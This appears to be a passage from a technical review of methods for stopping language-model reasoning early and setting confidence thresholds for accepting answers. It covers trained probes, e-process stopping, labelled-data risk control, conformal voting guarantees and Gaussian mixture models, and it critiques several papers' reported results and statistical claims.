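| Boppana and colleagues | Responses to MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and the option the model chose | No | Worked on GPQA Diamond without retraining, but only handles four options |
| Nagle and colleagues | About 80,000 labelled chains per model on maths, science and coding | No | Often stops later on unfamiliar subjects |
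| Akgül and colleagues | 1,400 to 2,800 maths problems per model, plus half as many for setting the threshold | Yes | Worked on commonsense questions, less well on hard maths |

Boppana and colleagues tested their probe on the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. When they stopped the reasoning at 95% probe confidence on MMLU, the probe's answers kept 97% of the model's original performance and saved 68% of the tokens. For a model with 90% accuracy, that would mean a drop to about 87%. On GPQA Diamond, they also kept 97% of performance and saved 50% of the tokens, but with a threshold of 80%. The probe transferred without retraining, but a developer would still have to find the right threshold for the new test. (The paper's abstract gives different savings, of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA Diamond.)

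MMLU is a favourable case for stopping early because many of its questions test recall. On 215 of 522 questions, the probe's confidence was at least 90% at the start of the reasoning and never fell below that. On GPQA Diamond, the probe's accuracy started near chance and rose gradually, which suggests that the model relied more on its reasoning to reach an answer.

TERMINATOR, the probe built by Nagle and colleagues, predicts at every token whether the answer has appeared and stops generation when most of the last ten predictions are positive. It shortened reasoning chains by 14–55% on average across four tests. With Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the average response time fell from 32.7 to 14.1 seconds.

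A second model labeled the training data by searching each chain for the first place where the reasoning reached the final answer. It failed on about a quarter of the 110,000 chains collected from Qwen3-8B. Nagle and colleagues left out those chains, which were nearly twice as long as the rest, so the training set contains too few long chains. When they trained the probe only on coding problems, it saved just 4% of tokens on GPQA's science questions. Stopping too late wastes tokens but doesn't cause errors. Each model needs its own probe, and the researchers don't expect one to transfer to a different model family without further training.

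LYNX checks whether to stop only when the model writes "hmm", "wait" or "alternatively". To create training labels, Akgül and colleagues made the model answer at each of these words and compared its answer with the known solution. The table shows results for the 32-billion-parameter model QwQ at two confidence settings, with one probe trained only on maths.

| Test | Full chain: accuracy | 0.95: accuracy | 0.95: tokens saved | 0.70: accuracy | 0.70: tokens saved |
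|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.2% | 93.7% | 26% | 84.1% | 58% |
| MATH-500 | 91.0% | 90.8% | 22% | 79.8% | 50% |
| AIME 2024 | 70.0% | 63.3% | 19% | 46.7% | 41% |
| CommonsenseQA | 84.6% | 84.9% | 25% | 84.4% | 61% |

The probe transferred better to commonsense questions than to harder problems in the subject it was trained on. This may be because CommonsenseQA questions need little reasoning, so almost any early exit would be safe. On AIME, the number of correct answers dropped by only two out of 30 at the 0.95 setting, but by seven at 0.70.

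Akgül and colleagues say that LYNX controls the rate of wrong exits, but the rule printed in the paper sets the threshold so that a chosen share of right exits pass, which doesn't limit how many wrong exits also pass. The rule would also make the 0.95 setting stop more readily than the 0.70 setting, the opposite of the published results. A developer should treat the setting as an adjustable threshold and measure the error rate directly.

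### Accumulating evidence along the chain

Lee, Han and Kim (2026) designed CES, the method in *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes*, to avoid both labelled data and a fixed confidence threshold. It uses *e-processes*, which are running totals of evidence that work like a series of bets. The anytime-valid tests for separate responses rely on the same idea. CES runs two e-processes along one chain, one collecting evidence for committing to the current answer and the other for abstaining.

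Both can use the same signal. In the version that worked best overall, the software draws a trial answer at every paragraph break and counts how many in a row have been identical. It caps the count at eight, divides it by eight and smooths the result. The score is 0.125 for a first answer and approaches 1 over a long run of identical answers.

The commit process compares this signal with its own slow-moving average. If φᵢ is the difference at checkpoint i and λᵢ is the stake, the total after t checkpoints is

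Eₜ = (1 + λ₁φ₁) × (1 + λ₂φ₂) × … × (1 + λₜφₜ).

The stake depends only on earlier checkpoints and is at most one half. The developer chooses α, and the model commits when the total reaches 1/α. Suppose the signal stays 0.4 above its average and the stake stays at one half. Each checkpoint then multiplies the total by 1.2, so the model commits after 13 checkpoints at α = 0.1 and after 26 at α = 0.01.

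The proof assumes that, given everything so far, the signal isn't expected to exceed its slow average at the next checkpoint. If that holds throughout the chain, the probability of ever committing is at most α, however often the software checks and even if the trial answers aren't independent.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this guarantee limits false alarms about the signal but doesn't cover whether the answer is correct. A wrong answer that persists for eight checkpoints raises the signal just as a right one does. The assumption then no longer holds, and the limit doesn't apply. They also prove a looser limit of α × c that allows for a rising signal, where c is at least the expected final total. Their estimates of c for the commit process ranged from 158 to 1,118. Even at α = 0.01, this limit is above 1, so it is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1.

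The measured error rates were much higher than α. Across three models and four maths tests, 26% of all chains at α = 0.1 and 13% at α = 0.01 were stopped at a wrong answer that the full chain would have corrected. Among chains that would have ended in a right answer, the rates were 36% and 19%. Lowering α reduces these errors, but a developer can't tell from its value how many to expect.

The second process lets the model abstain when a question looks unsolvable, so the system can pass it to a fallback instead of using the rest of the budget. Its value increases when the signal falls and decreases when the signal rises, by an amount that depends only on the direction of the change. With Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the method abstained much more often on problems the model couldn't solve than on those it could.

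Lee and colleagues compared CES with Conformal Thinking, which sets its thresholds on 50 held-out questions. Full chains were right 72.6% of the time. With at most half the tokens, CES reached 57.4% accuracy when it could both commit and abstain, compared with 44.1% for the best version of Conformal Thinking. When the methods could only commit, the gap was much smaller (56.7% compared with 54.5%). These token savings reduced accuracy far more than PUMA's did, although the two papers used different models and tests. CES also uses many tokens for trial answers, which would add 45–85% to a full chain's token count if drawn throughout.

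The abstain process can also miss cases where the model hasn't settled on an answer, because of how the signal is defined. If the model gives a different trial answer at every checkpoint, the count stays at one and the signal stays at 0.125. The process gathers no evidence for abstaining because the signal never falls.

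## Setting the threshold with labelled examples

The direct way to find out how many accepted answers will be wrong is to run the system on questions with known answers and count the wrong answers accepted at each threshold. A developer can't work this out from the setting alone, whether it is a threshold of 0.95 or the α in CES.

### From labelled questions to a threshold

The procedure has five steps:

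1. Collect questions like those the system will receive, and find the correct answer to each.
2. Run the whole stopping rule on every question, including any retries, the sample limit and whatever happens when a question reaches it. Record the final answer, its score and the tokens used.
3. For each candidate threshold, calculate accepted accuracy and the share of questions accepted, and plot one against the other.
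4. Choose the point on the curve that suits the job.
5. Fix every setting and run the rule once on fresh labelled questions.

Step 2 can reuse the same responses for every threshold. With 40 stored responses per question, you can replay any vote-counting rule that uses at most 40 responses per question.

Alves and Vermeersch plotted such a curve for their trained classifier. Accepting every answer gave 81% accuracy. A threshold that raised accuracy to 90% still accepted 85.5% of the answers, but one that raised it to 97% accepted only 38.2%. With the threshold set for 95% accuracy, 43% of the answers sent to human reviewers were wrong, compared with 19% of all answers, so reviewers found errors more than twice as often as they would have in a random sample.

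Step 5 is necessary because, when many thresholds are compared, the one that scores best often does so by chance. Alves and Vermeersch checked for this by choosing each threshold on nine tenths of the answers and testing it on the remaining tenth. They did this ten times. The trained classifier met all its targets, but a simpler model that used only the text of the question and answer reached 94.2% with a threshold chosen for 97%, so its error rate was nearly twice what was intended.

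The final check should measure both the errors and the share of cases accepted. *Safe to Stop?* (2026), which studies agents that order medical tests before making a diagnosis, freezes the whole stopping policy and then tests both on a fresh sample. Both are needed because a policy that refers every case to a doctor would make no errors but save no work.

### Why the whole rule needs testing

A stopping rule doesn't act on a typical score. It acts on the first score that passes, and a high score can be a fluke. Suppose that a chain of reasoning heading for a wrong answer has a 3% chance of passing the threshold at each checkpoint. If the checks were independent, it would pass at least once in 20 checkpoints 46% of the time. Real checkpoints share most of their text, so the true figure would be lower, but a developer who tested the score at one checkpoint would still expect far too few errors.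 (Retrying until a response passes causes the same problem.)

The remedy is to treat each question as one trial, as *Active Spiking Perception* (2026) does for 3D object recognition. Only the score at the moment the rule stops counts. Each labelled question then contributes one result, however many times the software checked whether to stop, so the repeated checks need no statistical correction.

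*Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) uses similar logic to set the threshold for a rule that ends the reasoning when the model's uncertainty gets too high. It takes the highest uncertainty in each past trace and sets the threshold from those maximums. With 99 past traces, setting the threshold at the 95th-lowest maximum limits the chance that a new trace of the same kind will ever cross it to at most 5%.

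### How many labels a claim needs

A developer who checks 60 accepted answers and finds no errors can say with 95% confidence only that the error rate among accepted answers is below about 5%. If the true error rate is e, the chance of seeing no errors in n accepted answers is (1 − e)ⁿ, which is about 5% when e is 4.9% and n is 60.

The table shows how many accepted answers it takes to support three different limits at 95% confidence.

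| Errors found | Error rate below 10% | Below 5% | Below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |
| 3 | 76 | 153 | 773 |

These counts are of accepted answers, so if the gate accepts 40% of questions, getting 59 accepted answers takes about 150 labelled questions. The accepted answers also have to come from different questions, because ten responses to each of six questions give evidence about only six questions.

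The table applies to a single threshold fixed in advance. Testing several makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted chance of a mistake by the number of thresholds tested. At 90% confidence and a 10% error limit, one threshold needs 22 accepted answers without an error, according to *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026). For ten thresholds, *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) gives 44. The requirement grows slowly, and a hundred thresholds would need 66.

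Another way is to choose the threshold on one set of labelled questions and test only that threshold on a second set. This requires no correction, but each set is smaller. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) did this with 20 different splits of its data, and the chosen rule passed in 12.

Very low error rates are hard to establish with either approach. *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (2026) tested 23 candidate rules in 20 repeats. It certified a rule at a 1.5% error limit in half the repeats, at 1% in a quarter, and at 0.5% in none.

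### Recalibration doesn't improve the ranking

Labelled answers can also turn a raw score into a probability. Logistic recalibration, or Platt scaling, fits two numbers a and b so that a score s becomes

1 / (1 + exp(−(a·s + b))).

With a = 5 and b = −1, raw scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 become 73%, 88% and 95%. Isotonic regression, which Zollo and colleagues used to match scores to agreement, can fit a more irregular pattern but needs more data.

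Logistic recalibration keeps the answers in the same order when a is positive, so the AUROC and the curve of accepted accuracy against share accepted don't change. In this example, accepting answers with a recalibrated probability of at least 95% is the same as accepting those with a raw score of at least about 0.8. Isotonic regression can't reverse the order of two answers either, but it can give them the same probability, which may slightly worsen the ranking.

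After Alves and Vermeersch recalibrated their eight scores, none had a calibration error above 0.020. But the trained classifier had a Brier score of 0.09, while the self-score had one of 0.15, hardly better than the 0.16 from always stating the average accuracy.

Recalibration is still worthwhile when the probability goes into a cost calculation. It can also improve a ranking across kinds of question if the developer fits a separate curve for each kind, because the curves add information about which kinds are harder.

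### Risk control

Risk control chooses a threshold while allowing for limited data. The developer sets an error limit and a confidence level, then runs the rule on the labelled questions with each candidate threshold. For each candidate, the software calculates an upper bound on the true error rate and keeps the candidate only if the bound is within the error limit. From those that remain, it selects the threshold that accepts the most answers or saves the most tokens. If none remain, the developer needs more labels, a better signal or a looser limit.

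*Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) uses this procedure for questions about medical images, with 100 candidate thresholds and a Bonferroni correction. It compares the result with a "plug-in" threshold, the most permissive one whose observed error rate is within the limit. The plug-in threshold doesn't guarantee that the true error rate is within the limit, because the observed rate may be lower than the true one.

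Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Thinking*, use risk control to decide when to end a chain of reasoning. Their method has two thresholds. The upper one stops the reasoning when the model is confident enough in its current answer. The lower one gives up on questions the model seems unlikely to solve, and it rises as the model uses its token budget B. After ω tokens, the required confidence is

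l + (u − l) / (1 + exp(−c(ω − sB))),

where l and u are the lowest and highest values, c sets the steepness and s sets the midpoint. With a budget of 10,000 tokens, l = 0, u = 0.9, c = 0.001 and s = 0.5, the model needs a confidence of 7% after 2,500 tokens, 45% after 5,000 and 83% after 7,500.

Stopping at the upper threshold is an error when the model's answer is wrong. The loss for stopping at the lower threshold is the fraction of the remaining checkpoints, counting the current one, at which the model would have had the right answer. If ten checkpoints remain and the model would have been right at four of them, the loss is 0.4. Wang and colleagues set the upper threshold first and then the lower one.

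For each candidate they add a safety margin to the observed average loss:

√(ln(1/δ) / 2n),

where n is the number of labelled questions and δ is the permitted chance of a mistake. With 50 questions and 95% confidence, the margin is 17 percentage points, so no threshold could pass for an error limit below 17%, even with no errors at all. The exact binomial calculation behind the table of label counts would give an upper limit of 5.8% in that case, which makes it a better choice when each result is simply right or wrong.

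Wang and colleagues tested the method with Qwen3-8B on 1,011 AIME problems, using 40 random splits with 50 problems each for setting the thresholds. The error rate on the remaining problems often exceeded the limit without the margin, but stayed below it when the margin was included. The margin covers only one candidate, and they acknowledge that searching many candidates requires a larger margin, which they did not use.

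The lower threshold helped most when the model could not solve many of the questions. When three quarters of the questions were solvable, the upper threshold alone gave most of the token savings. When half or fewer were solvable, many chains never reached the upper threshold and ran to the token limit, so adding the lower threshold used fewer tokens with similar accuracy.

The lower threshold can also raise the error rate among the answers that the upper threshold accepts. Suppose the upper threshold alone accepts 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, an error rate of 20%. If the lower threshold ends 20 of the chains that would have given right answers and none of the others, 60 right and 20 wrong answers remain, and the error rate rises to 25%. Wang and colleagues expect this only when new questions differ greatly from the labelled ones. A developer can check for it by testing both thresholds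 together on fresh data.

### A guarantee for the vote

*Conformal* methods give guarantees for a finite number of labelled examples without assuming any particular distribution of scores. *Pause and Reflect* (Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) applies one to a vote among 16 traces. If a separate reward model scores the traces, a trace with score q gets a weight of exp(q). The system answers only if the leading answer's share of the total weight is above a threshold.

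To limit confident errors to a share α of all questions, they choose the lowest threshold at which the observed share is at most

α − (1 − α)/n.

With 200 labelled questions and α = 10%, the rule may answer at most 19 of them wrongly. The limit is 19 rather than 20 because the calculation assumes the next question will also be an error, and (19 + 1)/201 is just under 10%.

The guarantee holds on average over possible sets of labelled questions, so a threshold chosen from one particular set can give an error rate above the limit. With Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K, the error rate averaged 9.6% over 20 random splits, with a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points.

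It also limits errors as a share of *all* questions, not just the accepted ones. The table shows the difference this makes when the limit is 10%.

| Test and model | Plain vote, all questions: accuracy | Plain vote: accepted accuracy | Plain vote: share accepted | Reward-weighted: accepted accuracy | Reward-weighted: share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 82.2% | 89.6% | 84.0% | 90.4% | 94.4% |
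| GSM8K, Qwen3-1.7B | 73.0% | 88.8% | 71.3% | 87.2% | 74.7% |
| MATH, Qwen3-1.7B | 71.2% | 87.3% | 71.2% | 87.4% | 74.9% |
| MATH, Gemma-4-E4B | 58.3% | 68.5% | 21.1% | 69.1% | 31.5% |
| MATH, hardest problems, Qwen3-8B | 53.7% | 84.4% | 49.8% | 83.7% | 54.8% |

For Gemma on MATH, the reward-weighted vote met the 10% limit mainly by declining two thirds of the questions, and 31% of the answers it accepted were wrong. A user who sees only the accepted answers would care about the 31%, so a developer should limit the error rate among accepted answers instead, although this requires more labelled examples.

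Declining questions raises accuracy only if right answers pass the threshold more often than wrong ones. If a share p of all answers is right, and a share R of the right answers and W of the wrong ones pass, accepted accuracy is

pR / (pR + (1 − p)W).

With p = 60%, R = 80% and W = 40%, accepted accuracy is 75%. If R and W are equal, accepted accuracy stays at 60% at any threshold. The method therefore can't raise accuracy when the samples agree on wrong answers as strongly as on right ones. The guarantee still holds, but the system can meet it only by declining more questions, both those it would get right and those it would get wrong.

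### When the questions or the model change

All these guarantees assume that the labelled and future questions are *exchangeable*, meaning that the next question could equally well have been any of those in the labelled set. A new group of users, a new model version or a different prompt can break this assumption.

Harder questions lower the accuracy of accepted answers, even if the score separates right answers from wrong ones as well as before. Suppose that 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones pass the threshold. If the model gets 80% of questions right, 94% of the accepted answers are right. If it gets only half right, that figure falls to 80% at the same threshold.

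*SCOPE* (2026) measured this effect with language models that judge which of two responses is better. A threshold set for a 10% error limit on an easier test led to error rates of up to 20% on harder ones. A threshold set on a harder test led to error rates of only 3.5–6.7% on easier ones, so it met the limit but rejected more cases than necessary.

A threshold can also become too strict to be useful. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) applied a threshold set on MMLU to ARC, another multiple-choice test. One model accepted 28.8% of the questions, compared with 69.5% using a threshold set on ARC itself, and the Qwen and Gemma models accepted none.

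The accuracy of the answers that Alves and Vermeersch's classifier accepted at a threshold of 0.5 fell from 95% to 88% on six new datasets. Their data can't show how much of the drop came from harder questions and how much from a change in the scores.

Changing the model is also risky. The combined score that Althoubi fitted on Gemma-3 was badly calibrated on Olmo-3, although its AUROC there was 0.837, close to the 0.870 of the score fitted on Olmo-3 itself. A score fitted on Qwen3 was as well calibrated on Olmo-3 as the one fitted on Olmo-3, so transfer sometimes works, but checking whether it has requires labelled answers from the new model.

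Choosing a new threshold or recalibrating the scores won't help if the ranking itself fails. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) reports that the AUROC of confidence scores fell to about 0.5, which is chance level, on much harder biomedical questions.

Lee and colleagues avoid tuned thresholds because of these differences between models, datasets and token budgets. But their alternative doesn't provide a reliable error rate for answers, so a developer who needs that rate still has to label some answers. Regularly checking a random sample of accepted answers after launch would show when the threshold has stopped working.

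### What multiple choice allows

Before blaming a signal for ranking answers poorly, a developer should work out how good the ranking could have been. On multiple-choice tests, lucky guesses limit how good it can be. Althoubi calculates this ceiling by assuming that the model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the options. For Gemma-3-12B on GPQA Diamond, the ceiling is 0.735. Under the same assumption, the model would know the answers to 181 out of 1,000 such questions and guess on the other 819, getting 205 right and 614 wrong.

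A perfect signal would rank all 181 known answers above every wrong one. It couldn't separate the 205 lucky guesses from the unlucky ones, so each lucky guess would outrank a wrong answer only half the time. Known answers make up 47% of the 386 right ones and lucky guesses 53%, so the maximum AUROC is 0.47 + 0.53/2, or about 0.73. Agreement's AUROC of 0.605 is still weak, but it is only 0.13 below that maximum, compared with 0.395 below a perfect score.

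Under the same assumption, if 95% of accepted answers have to be right, the best possible gate could accept only the 181 known answers and about 13 guesses, or 19% of the questions. If a threshold accepts more than that on the labelled questions and still reaches 95% accuracy, the result is probably partly luck.

Agreement stayed at least 0.094 below the ceiling in all 16 combinations of model and multiple-choice test. The ceiling isn't a strict limit, however. A model that reliably prefers a wrong option on some questions does worse than guessing on them, and a signal that could recognise those questions might exceed the ceiling.

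### Baselines to report

Results for a new threshold or signal mean little without three comparisons:

- Plain voting at equal cost, counting the tokens for trial answers, retries and any second model that scores the responses. Althoubi's combination of six signals beat simple agreement by 0.012 in AUROC when the results included the test used to fit it. On the four other tests, the average difference was zero.
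- Response length alone. Its AUROC reached 0.965 on the AMC mathematics competition, and other signals can be length in disguise. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, a count of hedging words such as "maybe" and "wait" had an AUROC of 0.807, which fell to 0.474 once Althoubi removed the effect of length. Length also transfers badly. Its AUROC dropped by 0.079 to 0.220 on tests other than the one used for fitting.
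- Always accepting the answer. At a threshold of 0.5, the self-score that Alves and Vermeersch tested had an accepted accuracy of 82%, but accepting every answer would have given 80%.

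## Setting the threshold without labels: mixture models

A developer with no labelled answers can still collect a confidence score for every response. If right answers tend to score high and wrong ones low, a histogram of the scores may have two humps, and the dip between them suggests a threshold. A *mixture model* formalizes this by treating the scores as draws from two or more overlapping distributions, called components, and estimating the position, spread and size of each. The developer then assumes that the component with the higher average contains the right answers, but can't confirm this from the scores alone.

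### Fitting two overlapping groups

Most versions use Gaussian (bell-shaped) components. With two of them, the density of a score s is

p(s) = π₁ N(s; μ₁, σ₁²) + π₂ N(s; μ₂, σ₂²),

where μ and σ are each component's mean and standard deviation, and the weights π₁ and π₂ add up to one. The *posterior* is the probability that a score came from a particular component. For component 1 it is

P(1 | s) = π₁ N(s; μ₁, σ₁²) / p(s).

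The usual way to estimate these values is expectation-maximisation (EM):

1. Start with a guess for both components.
2. Compute every score's posterior under the current estimates.
3. Recompute each component's weight, mean and variance, counting each score in proportion to its posterior. A score with a posterior of 0.58 counts as 0.58 of a response in component 1 and 0.42 in component 2.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

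Each round of EM leaves the observed scores at least as probable under the mixture model as they were before. EM can still converge to a poor solution, so developers should run it from several starting points.

Gaussians are symmetric and unbounded, so they are a poor match for scores that must lie between 0 and 1. Zhu, Ke and Lau (2023), in *Towards Self-Adaptive Pseudo-Label Filtering for Semi-Supervised Learning*, instead used Beta distributions, which stay within those limits and can be skewed in either direction. They trained image classifiers that label some of their own training images, and used the posterior to weight each of these labels. With only 40 human-labelled images from the CIFAR-10 dataset, the error rate was 7.5%, compared with 13.8% for a fixed confidence threshold of 0.95. They refitted the mixture throughout training, so the weights adapted as the classifier improved.

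### Accepting a first response

Kim and colleagues use a mixture model in the label-free version of ReASC, which accepts the first response to a question if its confidence score is at or above a threshold. To set the threshold, the software draws one response to every question in the batch and fits a mixture of two Gaussians to the scores. It then finds the lowest score that has a posterior probability of at least 0.9 of belonging to the component with the higher mean. The threshold is either that score or the higher mean, whichever is greater. The paper calls this version "online", but it needs scores from the whole batch before it can accept any response.

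| Model | GSM8K: accepted | GSM8K: accepted accuracy | MATH-500: accepted | MATH-500: accepted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28.1% | 93.5% | 17.6% | 88.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 33.3% | 98.4% | 28.2% | 98.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.9% | 97.4% | 31.8% | 93.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 40.6% | 99.4% | 36.2% | 97.3% |

The accepted responses were more than 90% accurate in seven of the eight cases. The exception was Llama on MATH-500, at 88.3%, which is still a large improvement on the 41% accuracy of all its first responses. On GSM8K the gate accepted fewer responses than the version whose threshold was set with labels, which accepted 49–61%. Across five models, label-free ReASC as a whole used 7–26% less computation than Adaptive-Consistency on GSM8K and 9–17% less on MATH-500. The largest loss of accuracy was 1.6 points, also for Llama on MATH-500.

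These are good results, but the mixture may contribute little to them. The gate is never below the higher component's mean, so it can accept at most half of that component. The underlying score also ranks answers well, with an AUROC of 0.86 for Gemma-3-4B on maths problems. A rule that accepted the top 30% of scores might have done about as well.

A harder test would be a benchmark where the model gets most answers wrong. Llama-3.2-3B got only 17.3% of its first responses right on GPQA Diamond. If a gate accepted 30% of those responses, including every right one, only 58% of the accepted responses would be right. A two-component fit would still produce a higher component, and the developer would still call it "correct". Kim and colleagues ran label-free ReASC on GPQA and found little change in overall accuracy, but they published accepted accuracy only for GSM8K and MATH-500. Overall accuracy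 is weak evidence about the gate, because accepting a wrong answer doesn't lower it when the vote would have been wrong too.

### Choosing which model writes the next step

A mixture model can also be used to decide when to switch from a small model to a large one. STEER, a method from *Confidence-Guided Stepwise Model Routing for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), does this partway through a solution. It scores each reasoning step by averaging the highest logit at each token. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before the softmax. In maths, the average includes only tokens in mathematical expressions.

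After each step, the software fits two Gaussians to the scores from all unfinished questions. If the posterior probability that a step's score belongs to the Gaussian with the higher mean reaches a threshold, the small model writes the next step; otherwise the large model does. The table shows averages over three maths tests and over three others, which cover planning, logic and questions that combine several facts.

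| Models | Tests | Small model: accuracy | Large model: accuracy | STEER: accuracy | Compute saved compared with large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4B and 12B | Maths | 36.2% | 44.9% | 44.9% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B and 7B | Maths | 35.3% | 38.7% | 39.3% | 38% |
| Gemma 3, 4B and 12B | Other | 47.8% | 63.4% | 58.0% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B and 7B | Other | 27.9% | 54.0% | 45.5% | 30% |

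STEER matched the large model in maths but lost 5 to 9 points elsewhere. The paper's abstract reports a 20% gain in accuracy on AIME with 48% less compute. In absolute terms, accuracy rose from 8.3% to 10.0%, which is about two more problems solved out of 120.

The evaluation also relied partly on labels. Lee and colleagues tried posterior thresholds at intervals of 0.1 and reported the best one. They did the same for the competing methods, so the comparison is fair, but a developer without graded answers wouldn't know which threshold to pick.

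### Filtering traces before a vote

*Believe Your Model* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes DistriVoting, which fits a separate mixture for each question. The method draws 128 traces, scores each by the model's confidence in the final step, and keeps those in the higher-confidence component. It then uses the discarded traces to identify a likely wrong answer. If that answer isn't also the leading answer among the kept traces, the method removes the traces that give it, refits the mixture and takes the final vote.

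With DeepSeek-R1-8B, the mixture raised the share of correct traces from 69.3% to 77.6%, and removing the likely wrong answers raised it to 80.4%. The final vote was correct on 77.0% of the 318 questions, compared with 73.1% for a plain vote, a difference of about 12 questions.

Most of that gain came from discarding weak traces. A weighted vote scored 76.6% among the traces that the mixture kept and 74.8% among the more confident half. The mixture also beat this fixed rule for all 12 combinations of Qwen3 model and reasoning mode, by 0.2 to 2.5 points. But keeping half is a crude baseline, since the best share to keep for Qwen3-8B ranged from 6% to 96%, depending on the test. Yang and colleagues report that choosing the traces separately for each question can beat even the best fixed share for a test.

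A filter can improve a vote without being good at telling right traces from wrong ones. The last column of the table shows how often the mixture classified a trace correctly, by keeping a right one or discarding a wrong one.

| Test | Right, all traces | Right, kept traces | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT 2025 | 60.4% | 76.7% | 72.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 64.5% | 71.7% | 56.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 86.8% | 93.9% | 66.2% |
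| AIME 2025 | 79.9% | 87.8% | 65.1% |
| BRUMO 2025 | 81.2% | 91.1% | 65.2% |
| **Average, weighted by questions** | **69.3%** | **77.6%** | **60.5%** |

Labeling every trace correct would have been accurate 69.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the mixture. The mixture beat this baseline only on HMMT 2025.

Suppose 69 of 100 traces are right, and the filter keeps 54 traces, of which 42 are right. The share of right traces rises to 78%, but 27 of the 46 discarded traces are also right. The filter classifies only 61 traces correctly: the 42 right ones it kept and the 19 wrong ones it discarded. A vote can still reach the right answer without those 27 right traces because 42 remain. A gate that used the same filter to accept or reject single answers would reject more right answers than wrong ones.

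A two-component fit always produces two groups, which is part of the problem. If all 128 traces are correct, the mixture will still label some of them as incorrect.

### A posterior that falls as confidence rises

A mixture of two Gaussians can make an answer look less likely to be right as its score rises, which should never happen. Suppose a fit gives equal weights to a "confident" component with mean 17 and standard deviation 1, and an "unconfident" one with mean 15 and standard deviation 2. For each score, the table shows the posterior probability of the confident component and, among all responses above that score, the share belonging to that component.

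| Score | Posterior at this score | Confident share above this score |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.21 | 66% |
| 16 | 0.58 | 73% |
| 17 | 0.77 | 76% |
| 18 | 0.79 | 70% |
| 19 | 0.67 | 50% |
| 20 | 0.34 | 18% |

The posterior peaks just below 0.80, at a score of 17.7, and then falls because the wider component has heavier tails. It accounts for nearly all the density far enough from the centre in either direction. A long tail of low scores can cause this, because the lower component has to widen to cover it. A Gaussian is symmetric, so the lower component's upper tail also gets longer and can extend past the confident component.

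Each of the three methods would go wrong on this fit in its own way:

- ReASC would find no score with a posterior of 0.9, and the published algorithm doesn't specify what to do then. If the software falls back on the confident component's mean of 17, only 76% of the accepted responses belong to that component.
- STEER, with a threshold of 0.5, would let the small model continue after a step that scored 16 but call the large model after one that scored 20.
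- DistriVoting would discard a trace that scored 20, if it assigns each trace to its more probable component.

If the upper component instead has the wider spread, very low scores also get a high posterior of belonging to it. With a standard deviation of 2 for the upper component and 1 for the lower, any score below about 11.3 has a posterior above 0.9. ReASC searches upwards from the lowest score, so a single response in that range would end the search. The component mean would then set the gate, and the 0.9 target would have no effect.

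Giving both components the same standard deviation σ solves this problem. The log-odds of the higher component are then

ln(π₁/π₂) + (μ₁ − μ₂)(s − (μ₁ + μ₂)/2)/σ²,

which rises steadily with the score. With means of 17 and 15, equal weights and a standard deviation of 1.5, the posterior reaches 0.9 at a score of 18.5. Only about 9% of responses would pass. The drawback is that the fit may be poor if the two groups really do have different spreads.

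The fall in the posterior might be real, since some wrong answers may have extremely high scores. Without labels, we can't tell whether they do or whether the fall only results from assuming a Gaussian shape.

### Why two Gaussians can fit better than one

Developers often justify the two-component model by showing that it fits better than a single Gaussian. More components can always fit the data more closely, so the comparison includes a penalty for each extra parameter. Two standard measures are the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria:

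AIC = 2k − 2 ln L and BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L,

where k is the number of parameters, n the number of scores and L the likelihood of the data under the fitted model. Lower is better. One Gaussian has two parameters and two Gaussians have five. According to *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), AIC estimates how well a model predicts new data, while BIC looks for the simplest model that the sample supports, so AIC tends to accept more components.

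Neither measure tests whether there are two kinds of answer. If scores from a single population have a long lower tail, two Gaussians can fit them better than one, with the second component covering the tail. The two-component model has the lower BIC if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 1.5 ln n, which is 0.019 per score with 500 scores but only 0.0014 with 10,000. With enough data, BIC will therefore favour two components even if the scores depart only slightly from a Gaussian.

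Statisticians in other fields know this problem well. *A fast and efficient Modal EM algorithm for Gaussian mixtures* (2020) simulated two groups, one of them skewed, and found that the model with the best BIC had three Gaussians, because the skewed group needed two. *Multivariate analysis of BATSE gamma-ray burst properties using skewed distributions* (2019) tested BIC and a variant of AIC on 100 simulated datasets, each with two Gaussian groups. BIC correctly picked two Gaussians over three every time, while the AIC variant rated three better in 23% of cases. When the true distributions were skewed, the two criteria agreed but consistently selected a wrong model.

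Kim and colleagues compared mixtures of one to four components for two models on two tests, and concluded that AIC and BIC both consistently favoured two components. The table shows how much lower each criterion was with two components than with one. A negative number means that one component did better. The last column uses BIC recalculated from the published AIC, since the two should differ by exactly k(ln n − 2).

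| Model and test | AIC | BIC, published | BIC, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K | 46.94 | 31.39 | 31.39 |
| Gemma-3-4B, GSM8K | 113.58 | 86.80 | 98.03 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH-500 | 11.09 | 3.45 | −1.55 |
| Gemma-3-4B, MATH-500 | 12.62 | 0.03 | −0.02 |

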